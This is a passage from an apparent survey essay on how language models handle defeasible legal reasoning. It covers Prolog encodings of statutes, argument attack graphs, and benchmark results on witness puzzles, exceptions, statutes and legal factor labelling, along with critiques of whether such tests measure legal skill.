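| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

All the models except Llama scored between 13% and 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the altered documents led most models to particular wrong answers. The evidence is thin for the study's conclusion that larger models defer more to false authority, because these scores are close together and Llama was also the worst at using correct documents.

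It is also unclear what a careful lawyer would have done. If a document gives 2019 as a regulation's expiry date and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it, only someone who remembers the real date can object. The better evidence of misplaced trust is that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory and still followed the altered text. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions concern legislation rather than cases. A version for precedent could include two conflicting decisions with their courts and dates, so the model could work out from the prompt alone which to follow.

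## Tests of rules with exceptions

A precedent stops binding when a higher court overrules it, and a statutory rule stops applying when an exception covers the case. The UK's *British Nationality Act 1981* makes a child born in the United Kingdom a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there. Nobody can check this for an abandoned newborn whose parents are unknown, so the Act treats the child as meeting the conditions "unless the contrary is shown". A newborn found abandoned in a Leeds railway station is a citizen on those facts. If the police then trace her parents and both turn out to be tourists, she is not a citizen, even though the earlier facts are all still true.

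In classical logic, if a conclusion *φ* follows from a set of premises *Γ*, it also follows from *Γ* together with any further premise *ψ*. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Legal reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Law relies on defeasible rules, which can have exceptions, because officials have to decide on the facts they have. A registrar, for example, can't rule out every possible exception before registering a birth.

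### A statute as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), by Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, translates parts of the Act into Prolog. A Prolog program is a list of rules of the form "this holds if these conditions hold", and the computer answers a question by searching for rules and facts that prove the answer. The research project COHUBICOL describes the work as a proof of concept in its catalogue of legal technology, under the entry *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022).

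Prolog handles exceptions with a device called negation as failure, which treats "not P" as true if the search for a proof of P fails. A simplified rule for the baby in Leeds would be:

`citizen(X) if found_abandoned(X) and not contrary_shown(X)`

The program finds no proof of `contrary_shown`, so it concludes that she is a citizen. If someone enters the fact that her parents were tourists, the program can prove `contrary_shown` and no longer reaches that conclusion. This matches "unless the contrary is shown" well but matches other rules badly, because the program treats whatever nobody has entered as false. If an official forgets to record that a mother was settled in the country, the program will conclude that her child is not a citizen.

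A user of such a program supplies the facts that it can't derive, and can ask how it reached an answer or why it needs a particular fact. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that the questions use the statute's own terms, so only someone who knows the case law can answer them reliably. Researchers tried adding reasons from the case law as further rules, but these reasons often conflict. In a trade-secret dispute, disclosure in negotiations is a reason to find no breach of confidence, and the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential is a reason to find one. If both are true, the program can prove both answers. In 1988 Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot suggested reading the two proofs as the arguments of the two sides, which left the problem of choosing between them.

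### Arguments and priorities

Bench-Capon and colleagues illustrate how arguments conflict with a dispute over Mary's stolen bike, which John has bought. Mary argues that the bike is hers because she is the original owner, and John argues that it is his because he bought it. Their conclusions contradict each other, and researchers call this a rebutting attack. Mary can also argue that John paid only €20 and so can't have bought the bike in good faith. This doesn't deny that he bought it, but it breaks the step from buying the bike to owning it, which makes it an undercutting attack. John can reply that he paid €25, an undermining attack on the fact Mary relied on. (She answers that €25 is suspiciously cheap too.)

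When two laws conflict, lawyers prefer the one from the higher authority, the more specific one or the more recent one. A program can represent each preference as a priority between rules. But these preferences can conflict. If a national statute from 1990 allows cycling on a path and a town by-law from 2020 forbids it, the statute has the higher authority but the by-law is more recent.

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor dealt with this in the mid-1990s by making the priorities open to argument. In their system, a claim that one rule outranks another is the conclusion of a defeasible rule, so the cyclist and the town can argue about it just as they argue about the path. A proof is a dialogue in which one player puts forward an argument, the other attacks it, and they take turns. The argument is justified if the first player can always answer until the opponent has no moves left.

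### Attack graphs

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung simplified the problem by ignoring the content of the arguments. He drew an attack graph, with each argument as a point and each attack as an arrow, and defined which arguments are acceptable from the arrows alone.

The most cautious of his definitions is the grounded extension. For any set of arguments *S*, let *F(S)* contain every argument whose attackers are all attacked by members of *S*. The grounded extension is the set reached by starting with the empty set and applying *F* until nothing changes. The first round adds the arguments with no attackers, the next adds the arguments they defend, and so on.

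Steging and colleagues use this definition to compute the answers to their witness puzzles, in which a model should believe witnesses unless someone testifies that they are lying. In one puzzle, Alice says that the train is late. Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. The attack graph has arrows from Bob and Charlie to Alice, and from Dan to Charlie.

1. Nobody attacks Bob or Dan, so *F(∅)* = {Bob, Dan}.
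2. Charlie's only attacker is Dan, and nobody attacks Dan, so Charlie stays out.
3. Alice has two attackers. Dan attacks Charlie, but nobody attacks Bob, so Alice stays out too.
4. The second round therefore gives *F*({Bob, Dan}) = {Bob, Dan}, and the calculation stops.

Bob's and Dan's arguments stand. Dan answers only one of Alice's two accusers, so his support isn't enough to defend her. Nobody should believe Alice, but that doesn't show that the train is on time.

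Without Bob's testimony, the first round would accept only Dan's argument. The second would add Alice's, because Dan attacks Charlie, her only remaining accuser. Researchers call this reinstatement, because Dan's attack restores an argument that Charlie's attack had defeated. Adding Bob's testimony removes the conclusion, which makes the puzzle nonmonotonic.

The puzzles contain no loops, so all of Dung's main definitions give the same answer. If Alice and Bob had accused each other, the grounded extension would be empty, while a more permissive definition would give two acceptable sets, one with each witness. Attack graphs also leave out the standard of proof. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a model by Kathleen Freeman and Arthur Farley in which a "scintilla of evidence" requires only one defendable argument, while the ordinary civil standard requires one that outweighs the other side's.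 Mason's case reached a jury under the lower standard, and a calculation that used the higher one might have kept it from the jury.

### How the models of 2024 did

Steging and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on three kinds of puzzle. The 2,500 linear puzzles have a single line of accusation and up to 25 witnesses. The 2,540 branching puzzles have several lines, as in the example, and up to 15 witnesses. The 2,540 shuffled puzzles are the branching ones with the statements in random order.

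The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, for the last two kinds, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), explained below. The last row shows how a program that always answered "no" would score.

| Model | Linear, correct | Branching, correct | Shuffled, correct | Branching, MCC | Shuffled, MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 87% | 90% | 49 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 52% | 75% | 24 | 32 |
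| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65% | 46% | 76% | 14 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 58% | 79% | 17 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59% | 34% | 62% | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 75% | 83% | 21 | 21 |
| Always "no" | 48% | 91% | 91% | 0 | 0 |

On the linear puzzles, most models answered "yes" too often. GPT-4o got 92% right when Alice was believable and only about 51% when she was not. It nearly always solved the puzzle with just Alice and Bob, but did badly with four or any larger even number of witnesses. GPT-4o-mini often failed even with two. In one answer it treated Alice as believable because nothing supported Bob's accusation, although its instructions were to believe Bob unless someone accused him.

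GPT-4o got the four-witness example wrong. It started with Alice, worked down the list to Dan, and reasoned that since nobody contradicts Dan, Charlie is lying and Alice is truthful. It had mentioned Bob but left him out of its conclusion. When the same puzzle began with Dan and ended with Alice, GPT-4o answered correctly. Steging and colleagues suggest that the model tends to accept whatever it reads first.

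The seventh model, o1-preview, was OpenAI's first to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved all 75 linear puzzles it received. Because it was expensive to run, it received only 262 branching puzzles, all of which GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed. It solved 240 of them, and in all 22 of its mistakes it treated Alice as credible although she had been discredited.

Models sometimes solved a puzzle with one set of names and failed the same puzzle with another. The names may have caused the difference, or the models' answers may vary from run to run, which the study did not test.

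### Why accuracy misleads

On either the branching or the shuffled puzzles, no model in the table beats the program that always answers "no". The answer to a branching puzzle is "yes" only if every line of accusation leading to Alice has an even number of witnesses, because one odd line is enough to discredit her. With more witnesses, there are more ways to have an odd line. The generator used all 508 possible patterns with up to 15 witnesses, and Alice is believable in only 45 of them, or 8.85%.

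A model can get high accuracy by mostly answering "no", because Alice is not believable in most of the puzzles. GPT-4o-mini scored 75% on the branching puzzles and GPT-4o scored 52%. But GPT-4o-mini recognised only 127 of the 225 puzzles in which Alice was believable, while GPT-4o recognised 213. GPT-4o also wrongly believed Alice in 1,212 puzzles.

The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four possible results. Let *TP* and *TN* be the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and *FP* and *FN* the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" answers. Then

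MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The MCC is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for answers unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every answer is wrong. Steging and colleagues multiply it by 100. For GPT-4o on the branching puzzles, *TP* = 213, *TN* = 1,101, *FP* = 1,212 and *FN* = 12, which gives 0.24. These counts are calculated from the published rates. The study's table of branching results swaps the labels of the recall and precision columns, but this doesn't affect the MCC. A program that always answers "no" makes the formula 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

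Shuffling the statements into random order raised every model's accuracy, but much of the rise came from models answering "yes" less often. By the MCC, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved, both Claude models got worse, and the other two hardly changed.

Two models with the same MCC can make different kinds of mistakes. On the shuffled puzzles, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score 32. GPT-4o wrongly accepted what Alice said 570 times and wrongly rejected it 53 times, while Claude wrongly accepted it 115 times and wrongly rejected it 146 times. A court that cares more about one kind of error therefore needs these counts as well as the MCC.

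### Changing an answer when the facts change

The witness puzzles present all the testimony at once, but in a real dispute the facts come out gradually. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) describes a program that generates conversations in which a model gets one new fact at a time. The program uses meaningless words, such as "kitylu" and "deraw", so that a model can't answer from memory. Blair-Stanek and colleagues invented statutes for GPT-3 for the same reason.

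Each conversation starts with some general rules and a claim to judge. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and answers again after each new fact. In an example written in the style of the test, kitylus are normally atool, atool things are normally deraw, and Bem is a kitylu. If the claim is that Bem is deraw, the model should answer "yes". If it then learns that Bem is an exception and is not atool, it no longer has a reason to accept the claim, so its answer should change. If it instead learns something irrelevant about Bem, its answer should stay the same.

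Some conversations use default rules like these, sometimes with sources of different reliability. In these, the model must also say after each fact whether it strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. Other conversations are about inheritance, in which members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them, and the model must ignore exceptions that apply only to a neighbouring category. A program computes the right answers using a 1990 theory of inheritance co-authored by John Horty, who later developed the reason model of precedent.

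The test has 900 conversations with 18,390 question turns, and the team ran nine models on it in ten configurations. The table shows the accuracy of five of them. The harder conversations have longer chains of rules and more distractions.

| Model | Default rules, easy | Default rules, hard | Effect of new fact, easy | Effect of new fact, hard | Inheritance, easy | Inheritance, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
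| Gemma-4-12B | 87% | 79% | 62% | 53% | 95% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B, without written working | 79% | 65% | 59% | 51% | 91% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 56% | 95% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 31% | 53% | 42% | 80% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 39% | 43% | 29% | 64% | 42% |

The inheritance figures are averages over two versions of the task. GPT-5-mini, Gemma-4-31B and the version of Qwen3-32B that writes out its working did better than these models.

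Sadhu and colleagues then took the turns where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the claim with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. With default rules, GPT-5.1 changed its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time, and the gap between the two accuracies was 94 percentage points. The gap for Qwen3-32B was 67 points when it answered without written working and 1 point when it wrote out its working. They call this confirmation bias, after people's tendency to accept evidence that fits what they already think. Of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type they could test, 17 showed a statistically significant gap.

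Some models labelled the new fact as weakening the claim but still answered "yes". GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the defeating facts this way, but changed its answer only 20% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 85% and 15%.

The facts in these turns defeated the claim, so "yes" was wrong. In ordinary English, though, the two answers don't contradict each other, because a lawyer can accept that a witness has weakened her case and still think she will win. The result may therefore show that models treat an exception as one more consideration to weigh, when it should stop the rule from applying. GPT-5-mini usually corrected itself in the end, and kept its original answer in only 2% of conversations where the right answer changed.

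The order of the questions also matters. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact before the main question, Gemma-4-31B's success at recognising a weakening fact fell from 97% to 26%, and most of the other models tested also did much worse. If the models had recognised the effect independently of the main question, the order should have made little difference. The researchers suggest that answering the main question first helps a model work out the effect.

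The irrelevant facts are the control. In one of the inheritance tasks, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of them, and GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. GPT-5.1 seems to err towards keeping its answer, unlike GPT-5.2 on the edited Chinese criminal cases.

### Real statutes, with and without a solver

Real statutes are longer than these puzzles, and a model has to find the relevant exception as well as apply it. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that test deontic reasoning, which is reasoning about obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Each task comes with the rules needed to answer it. The tasks cover federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals, and more than 5,300 of them are yes-or-no questions about housing.

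A model can answer a question directly, or translate the rules and facts into a Prolog program, which a solver then runs. Sergot and colleagues used a similar method in 1986, but here the model does the translating and must repeat it for each case. The solver applies the rules exactly as written, so any mistake must come from the translation.

The main results cover only a hard subset of 251 tasks. The table shows how o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when answering directly, writing a program, and writing a program after seeing examples.

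| Task | o3, direct | o3, program | o3, program with examples | Claude, direct | Claude, program | Claude, program with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Baggage fees | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| True or false claims about tax | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 52.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
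| Housing law | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers. The others show macro-F1, which averages separate scores for the "yes" and "no" cases, so a model can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Most figures have a margin of error of 10 to 20 points, because each task has only 28 to 80 hard items.

Writing a program helped the models a great deal with baggage fees once they had seen examples. It also helped with housing law but mostly hurt on true-or-false claims about tax. Claude's score of 7.2 on immigration appeals is strangely low, since half of those appeals succeeded and random guessing would score about 50. Unreadable answers count as wrong, so Claude may have given many answers in the wrong format.

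These scores are low partly because of how the hard subset was selected. Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt every task twice by writing a program, and shortlisted a task for the subset if any of the six attempts failed. People then removed the ambiguous tasks. The selection is therefore biased against those three models, and against writing programs in particular. The hard subset is also a poor guide to how often a model would fail on ordinary cases.

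Dou and colleagues examined the programs for hard tasks on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed every time. In housing law, more than 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule, an error that a solver can't correct. In baggage fees, most were mistakes in arithmetic or thresholds, and in the tax calculations about half came from misstating the facts, such as a taxpayer's filing status.

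### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested exceptions more directly in *Confidently Wrong*, which compares language models with a rule engine. They work for Aethis, the company that develops the engine, so they have a commercial interest in finding that the models fail.

One of their tests uses an invented law on who may crew a spacecraft. An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless. An applicant therefore meets the requirement if

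(hours ≥ 500 and licence) or (age ≥ 60 and not orbital) or (hours ≥ 1,000).

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies under the last exemption. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted him every time. Opus also rejected a 60-year-old with 999 hours and a licence who was applying for an orbital mission. He meets the basic requirement and doesn't need an exemption, so the exceptions seem to have led the model to get an easy case wrong.

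Another test uses an invented insurance policy for building projects, modelled on real clauses. The policy never pays to repair a defective part, but it covers damage that the defect causes to other property. It doesn't cover damage done to reach the defect unless the project is worth at least £100 million. Even then, it excludes this damage for design defects unless the project is worth at least £500 million. In March GPT-5.4 wrongly refused a claim involving a design defect on a project worth exactly £500 million, and correctly allowed the same claim at £800 million.

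Aethis's engine answered all 225 scenarios in the study correctly, but the correct answers were those that followed from the formal rules it was running. The result therefore shows that the engine applies its rules consistently. It doesn't show whether they translate the law accurately.

The study's comparison on nine LegalBench tasks is fairer, because other people wrote those questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules. On hearsay, which concerns when a court may admit an out-of-court statement as evidence, the combination got 45 of 47 questions right, while Claude alone got 35. On one type of loan clause, the combination got all 27 right and Claude alone got 16. On the other seven tasks, their scores differed by no more than three percentage points. Aethis prepared and tested its rules in advance, whereas the models in Dou and colleagues' study had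 to write new ones for each case. This may be why the engine helped Claude more consistently than the solver did.

### Failures that expired

Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right in March. Simpson and colleagues reran each of the other seven ten times, and Opus got all 70 attempts wrong. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, its chance of success on each was below 4.2%, with 95% confidence. For a single scenario, ten failures only show that the chance was below about 26%. When a different prompt told Opus to consider each exemption separately, it wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven but wrongly accepted 20, and its score fell to 44.

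In April the team ran the whole test again with the same prompt and the same model name. Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right.

| Model | Test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Insurance | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

The April insurance test included 16 new scenarios. Opus's improvement was almost certainly not luck, because a model that had failed 70 times in a row would very rarely pass six of the same seven scenarios by chance. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the companies changed their models without announcing it.

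That is plausible, but the test setup may also have changed, and the team has already found serious faults in it. An early version of the study reported that GPT-5.3 got 3 of 11 insurance scenarios right, and the figure rose to 7 after the team found that its software had been cutting off some answers. The team also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 did worse with less reasoning effort, after a rerun gave 11 out of 11 instead of the original 7. The team did not repeat the 70 attempts in April, so nobody knows how reliable the new answers are.

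The cause makes little difference to anyone relying on the March result. If a lawyer read in March that Opus 4.6 couldn't handle a veteran's exemption, about six weeks later that was no longer true. The 70 failures were good evidence that the model's mistakes were systematic at the time, but they didn't show that the mistakes would last.

The random choice of questions does not seem to cause the variation in scores, at least in tests like DERELAB. Sadhu and colleagues generated 20 new sets of easy questions, and each model scored about the same on all of them. So if a tester gets a very different score a month later, the model or the software is a more likely cause than the questions.

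Models can fail again on harder questions, though not necessarily often. In April, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 more insurance scenarios designed to make the models fail. Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 right, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each got 19. GPT-5.4 got all 20 when set to low reasoning effort, apparently because it had answered without any extended reasoning at its default setting. All three configurations that made mistakes failed the same scenario, in which a gap in the cover defeats the claim before the exception for large projects can apply.

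Published scores should include the date, the exact model version and the settings. Anyone who plans to rely on a failure should first rerun the questions the model got wrong.

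## Whether formal tests measure legal skill or puzzle solving

A failure that recurs when the test is rerun matters only if the test measures a skill lawyers need. Clients don't hire lawyers to work out which of fifteen witnesses is lying about a train, so critics can reasonably ask whether results on such puzzles predict the quality of a model's legal work.

### From a story to a list of factors

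The CATO-based tests give a model each case as a ready-made list of factors. In practice, a lawyer has to find the factors in a client's story, for example by recognising that mixing a drink out of customers' sight is a security measure (F6). The tests leave out this step, which researchers call factor ascription and which may be the hardest part of comparing cases.

Much of the evidence on how well models identify legal factors in court opinions comes from Kevin Ashley, Jaromir Savelka and their colleagues, who studied American opinions about traffic stops. Police need reasonable suspicion to hold a driver while they wait for a drug-sniffing dog, and courts look for factors such as nervousness or an unusual travel plan. Seven law students spent two months labelling 211 of these opinions by hand. In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), Gray, Savelka and colleagues had GPT-4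 label the sentences of such opinions with one of 18 factors or with none.

GPT-4 chose the same label as an expert for 80% of sentences. But about nine sentences in ten describe no factor, so a program that never found one might have agreed with the expert more often. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.41. Human annotators had scored 0.57 on the same task in an earlier study. The team also compared the factors that GPT-4 and the expert found in each opinion. On average, both found 63% of the factors that either found. GPT-4 would score about that if it found three of an opinion's four factors and added one that wasn't there. A model that made such mistakes would often list the wrong distinctions between two cases, even if it compared them perfectly.

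Some of these disagreements are not mistakes. In related work, the team judged about 90% of GPT-4's labels comparable to a reasonable annotator's. Competent people therefore give different answers in factor ascription, as they do in essay marking.

Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) used a less direct check in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*. They trained simple statistical programs to predict from the factors whether the court had found reasonable suspicion, and compared predictions based on an expert's labels with those based on a language model's. The table shows the Matthews correlation for two kinds of program, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

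| Who labelled the opinions | Whose list of factors | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Experts' | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | Experts' | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | Experts' | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | Drafted by a model, edited by a person | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | Drafted by a model, edited by a person | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Llama's labels were nearly as useful as the expert's. But the team tested on only about 35 cases, a fifth of the 174, so small differences in the table mean little. A model can also mislabel a case without changing the predicted outcome. Lists that a model had both drafted and edited did worst overall.

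The newest figures are much higher, but for an easier task. In October 2026 *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* returned to CATO's 26 factors. One language model wrote nearly 7,000 passages of two to four sentences, each meant to express a particular factor, and two others checked the labels. A person who checked 220 passages without seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 217 (98.6%). However, the researchers had already removed doubtful passages by keeping only those whose factor the checking models confirmed. A program that looked only at words and pairs of adjacent words could also tell the passages apart almost perfectly, so the task needed little legal judgment. The researchers suggest using harder passages next, such as one in which somebody other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

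Language models still have difficulty with longer texts. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2026), in *Retrieval-Based Multi-Label Legal Annotation*, tested ways to attach labels from large sets to long legal documents. They report that GPT-5.2, given no examples, scored 40 out of 100 on a measure that weights rare and common labels equally. A cheaper method, which chose labels by finding similar texts, scored 49. These labels were not CATO factors, so the result is only a rough guide to how well models identify those factors. Held and Habernal (2025), in *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, found that Llama 3 was no better at identifying types of argument in judgments than a much smaller model trained on legal text. In March 2026, *Large Language Models and Empirical Legal Studies* (Savelka) still listed how to validate automatic labelling as an open question.

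Judicial opinions also make the step easier than it is in practice, because the judge has already picked out the facts that matter, whereas no one has done this for a client's emails.

Defenders of formal tests can reply that separating the steps is useful. If a model gets a ready-made list of factors and still fails, poor reading of the facts can't be the cause. A tester who wants to include ascription can run each item twice, once with the list and once with the story. The drop in score shows how much worse the model does when it must ascribe the factors itself. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a suitable collection of 172 real trade-secret cases that legal experts have labelled with the 26 factors. Models have probably seen many of these opinions in training, so a tester would also need some newly written stories.

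### Who decides the right answer

The solver's answers depend on choices Zhang and colleagues made about which links in their hierarchy of factors are strong and when one factor blocks another. Other choices could change the answers for the simplified version of Mason's case. In that version, the plaintiff's security measures (F6) keep the missing nondisclosure agreement (F4) from being a significant distinction, because both bear on whether she guarded her secret. If the hierarchy made F6's link to that concern weak and the link from her disclosure in negotiations (F1) strong, F1 would block F6, and F4 could become significant.

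A tester can work out from the definitions which answers depend on these choices.

- A distinction is significant under any choice of strengths if the other case contains no factor for the same side that bears on any of the same concerns.
- It is not significant under any choice if the other case does contain such a factor and, on at least one shared concern, contains nothing for the opposing side.
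- Otherwise the strengths can decide the answer, and the tester should score these items separately or leave them out.

Zhang and colleagues did not report their results this way, so nobody knows how many of the models' errors were on the contestable items.

Formal models can also differ in how they structure a legal question. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes several ways to decide whether information is a trade secret. Suppose the plaintiff took no security measures (F19), but she was the only maker of the product (F15) and her information saved the defendant a great deal of time (F8). If a rule requires both value and secrecy, she loses. If a court may weigh one against the other, great value might make up for poor secrecy. A court could also weigh the individual factors directly, without grouping them under value and secrecy, and two of the three favour her. Each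 approach is a recognised model of legal reasoning, so an answer key based on only one would mark some sensible answers as wrong.

The usual defence of formal tests is that the prompt contains the rules, so the model only has to follow them. Lawyers also have to follow a court's test, even if they would have written it differently. This is a good defence, but it narrows what the score means. A wrong answer shows that the model did not follow a stated method, but not necessarily that it would misjudge a real case.

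### What the formal models leave out

Linna and Linna describe what a judge has to do before comparing any cases. They did not test language models, but the formal tests leave out much of the work they describe. Suppose a customer in Finland sues a seller in another EU country over a small sum. The judge must decide whether the Finnish courts can hear the case and, separately, which country's law applies. If the customer has chosen the optional European Small Claims Procedure, only the Helsinki District Court can hear it. The judge must then find the version of the law that was in force at the time, including any transitional provisions, and check whether a consumer statute displaces the general law of sales. Under some special statutes, provisions of general ones apply only "where applicable", so the judge must decide how much of them to apply.

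Linna and Linna also list separating the binding reason for a decision from passing remarks, interpreting general clauses such as "reasonableness", resolving conflicts between provisions, and applying the burden of proof. A judge must decide a case even when the law is unclear.

Formal models exist for several of these tasks, but most tests of language models don't use them. Some of these formal models rank rules by authority and date, and others represent standards of proof. The reason model of precedent takes the court's reason as an input, so it doesn't help separate a holding from a passing remark.

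Of these omissions, researchers have studied values most. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005), in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, tested a model in which each factor promotes a social value. For example, taking security measures promotes the value that people should take reasonable steps to protect their own interests. A past decision shows which values the court preferred, and this preference can settle conflicts between factors that no court has yet compared.

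Suppose a plaintiff won because of her security measures (F6), although competitors could reverse-engineer her product (F16). The next plaintiff's product can also be reverse-engineered, and she took no security measures, but she told outsiders the secret only under confidentiality restrictions (F12). Under the reason model the precedent doesn't bind, because its reason is missing. Under the value-based model she wins if F12 promotes the same value as F6. The value-based model may be closer to how a judge thinks, but the modeller has to make more decisions. Chorley and Bench-Capon list seven open questions, such as how to compare sets of values and whether two factors that promote the same value count for more than one. The CATO-based test has an answer to a similar question built in, since a single substitute factor is enough to downplay a distinction.

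Value-based models therefore address the purposes behind the law. They also address open texture to some extent, because a purpose can guide a judge when the wording doesn't. They can represent a change in a court's preferences, which is one reason for overruling a case, but they don't address jurisdiction, passing remarks or the burden of proof. They start from cases that somebody has already described in factors, so the objection about ascription applies to them too.

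Heydari and Leowald are more optimistic about open texture. Following Horty, they argue that each new precedent adds to the ranking of reasons, so fewer cases remain open over time. This is true of cases that involve familiar reasons, but when a case raises a new kind of reason, such as the ambulance's emergency in their park example, the court is again free to decide.

Testers can use real legal material to cover some of what formal tests leave out. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz had experts label 239 real citations by whether and how a later court had treated the precedent negatively. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at sorting them into broad categories, getting 79.1% right. An error rate of one in five would soon get a lawyer into trouble if the errors were missed overrulings, but some may have concerned milder criticism, and newer models may do better.

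### Whether lawyers would pass

A simple solver gets 100% on these tests but could not do a lawyer's job. Defenders of the tests reply that passing is a necessary sign of legal reasoning but was never meant to be sufficient, and that a failure shows which step went wrong. In the CATO-based test, for example, all the models could list distinctions, but most of their trouble came at a later step, judging which distinctions an opponent could explain away.

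This reply assumes that competent lawyers would pass, and on some items they surely would. A lawyer has made a mistake by anyone's standard if she thinks a plaintiff should win but changes her mind when the plaintiff's case gets stronger, or if she claims that a precedent contains a fact it doesn't.

It is much less clear for the significant distinctions. A lawyer relying on her own judgment might well call a missing nondisclosure agreement significant, because the defendant never promised anything. She would lose the mark because her opponent has a reply at a more general level of the hierarchy. She would probably do better by tracing the links on the diagram instead, but the test would then measure her patience and care. One misjudged distinction makes a whole answer wrong, so a score well below 100% wouldn't rule out competence.

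Ashley and Aleven wrote CATO to teach law students, which suggests they saw its moves as skills that lawyers need and beginners lack. This supports treating the individual moves as legal skills, but it doesn't show that a good lawyer could apply the blocking rules without error.

No human baseline appears to exist for the formal tests. Zhang and colleagues compare models only with one another and leave a larger role for legal experts to future work. Of the studies Prakken reviewed, only two compared models with people, and both used exams. Without a baseline, it is too early to treat the low scores on the hardest task as evidence that the models lack legal skill. The scores do show that the models failed to follow explicit instructions, which matters for any work that depends on following them.

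### Training on generated items

Developers can use a generator of new test items to train models, and Heydari and Leowald want them to do so. In their proposal, a language model translates a legal text into a formal language, a program checks the result, and training rewards the model when the check succeeds. This method has worked well in mathematics, where programs can check proofs.

If a developer trained a model on millions of factor comparisons, the model's score would rise, but the test would no longer be independent evidence of legal skill. The model might learn patterns specific to one generator, such as cases with exactly four factors or a hierarchy that never changes. This differs from ordinary contamination because the model would still be solving items it had never seen.

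Law students also improve by practising on made-up cases, and their skill is still considered real. The same could be true of a model if its skill transfers. A tester can change the hierarchy to one from another field of law, present the facts as a story, or use cases with ten factors, and see whether the trained model still does better than it did before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current models may do badly partly because their training in reasoning concentrates on mathematics and logic, so training on legal items may well produce real gains.

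Formal checks have practical value too. Heydari and Leowald mention that translating French family-benefit rules into a programming language for law exposed an error in the government's software. For deadlines and benefits, a model that passes the check has done much of the required work, if the translation of the law is right.

For vaguer standards, their checker can confirm only that an argument covers every required step and that the steps follow from one another. It can't judge the premises. A model rewarded for this would learn to write complete, orderly arguments whose premises could still be weak, which is what worried the Polish examiners. People should therefore put less trust in the form of an answer when a model has been trained this way.

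### Whether analogy is a form of reasoning

Tests of case comparison also rest on the assumption that comparing cases is a skill, which some legal theorists deny. The American law professors Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a judge can't decide a case by likeness alone and needs a rule or principle that picks out which likenesses matter. She finds it by ordinary moral reasoning, which anyone can do, and applies it by deduction. On this view, what lawyers call analogy is either one of these two kinds of reasoning or an unexplained intuition.

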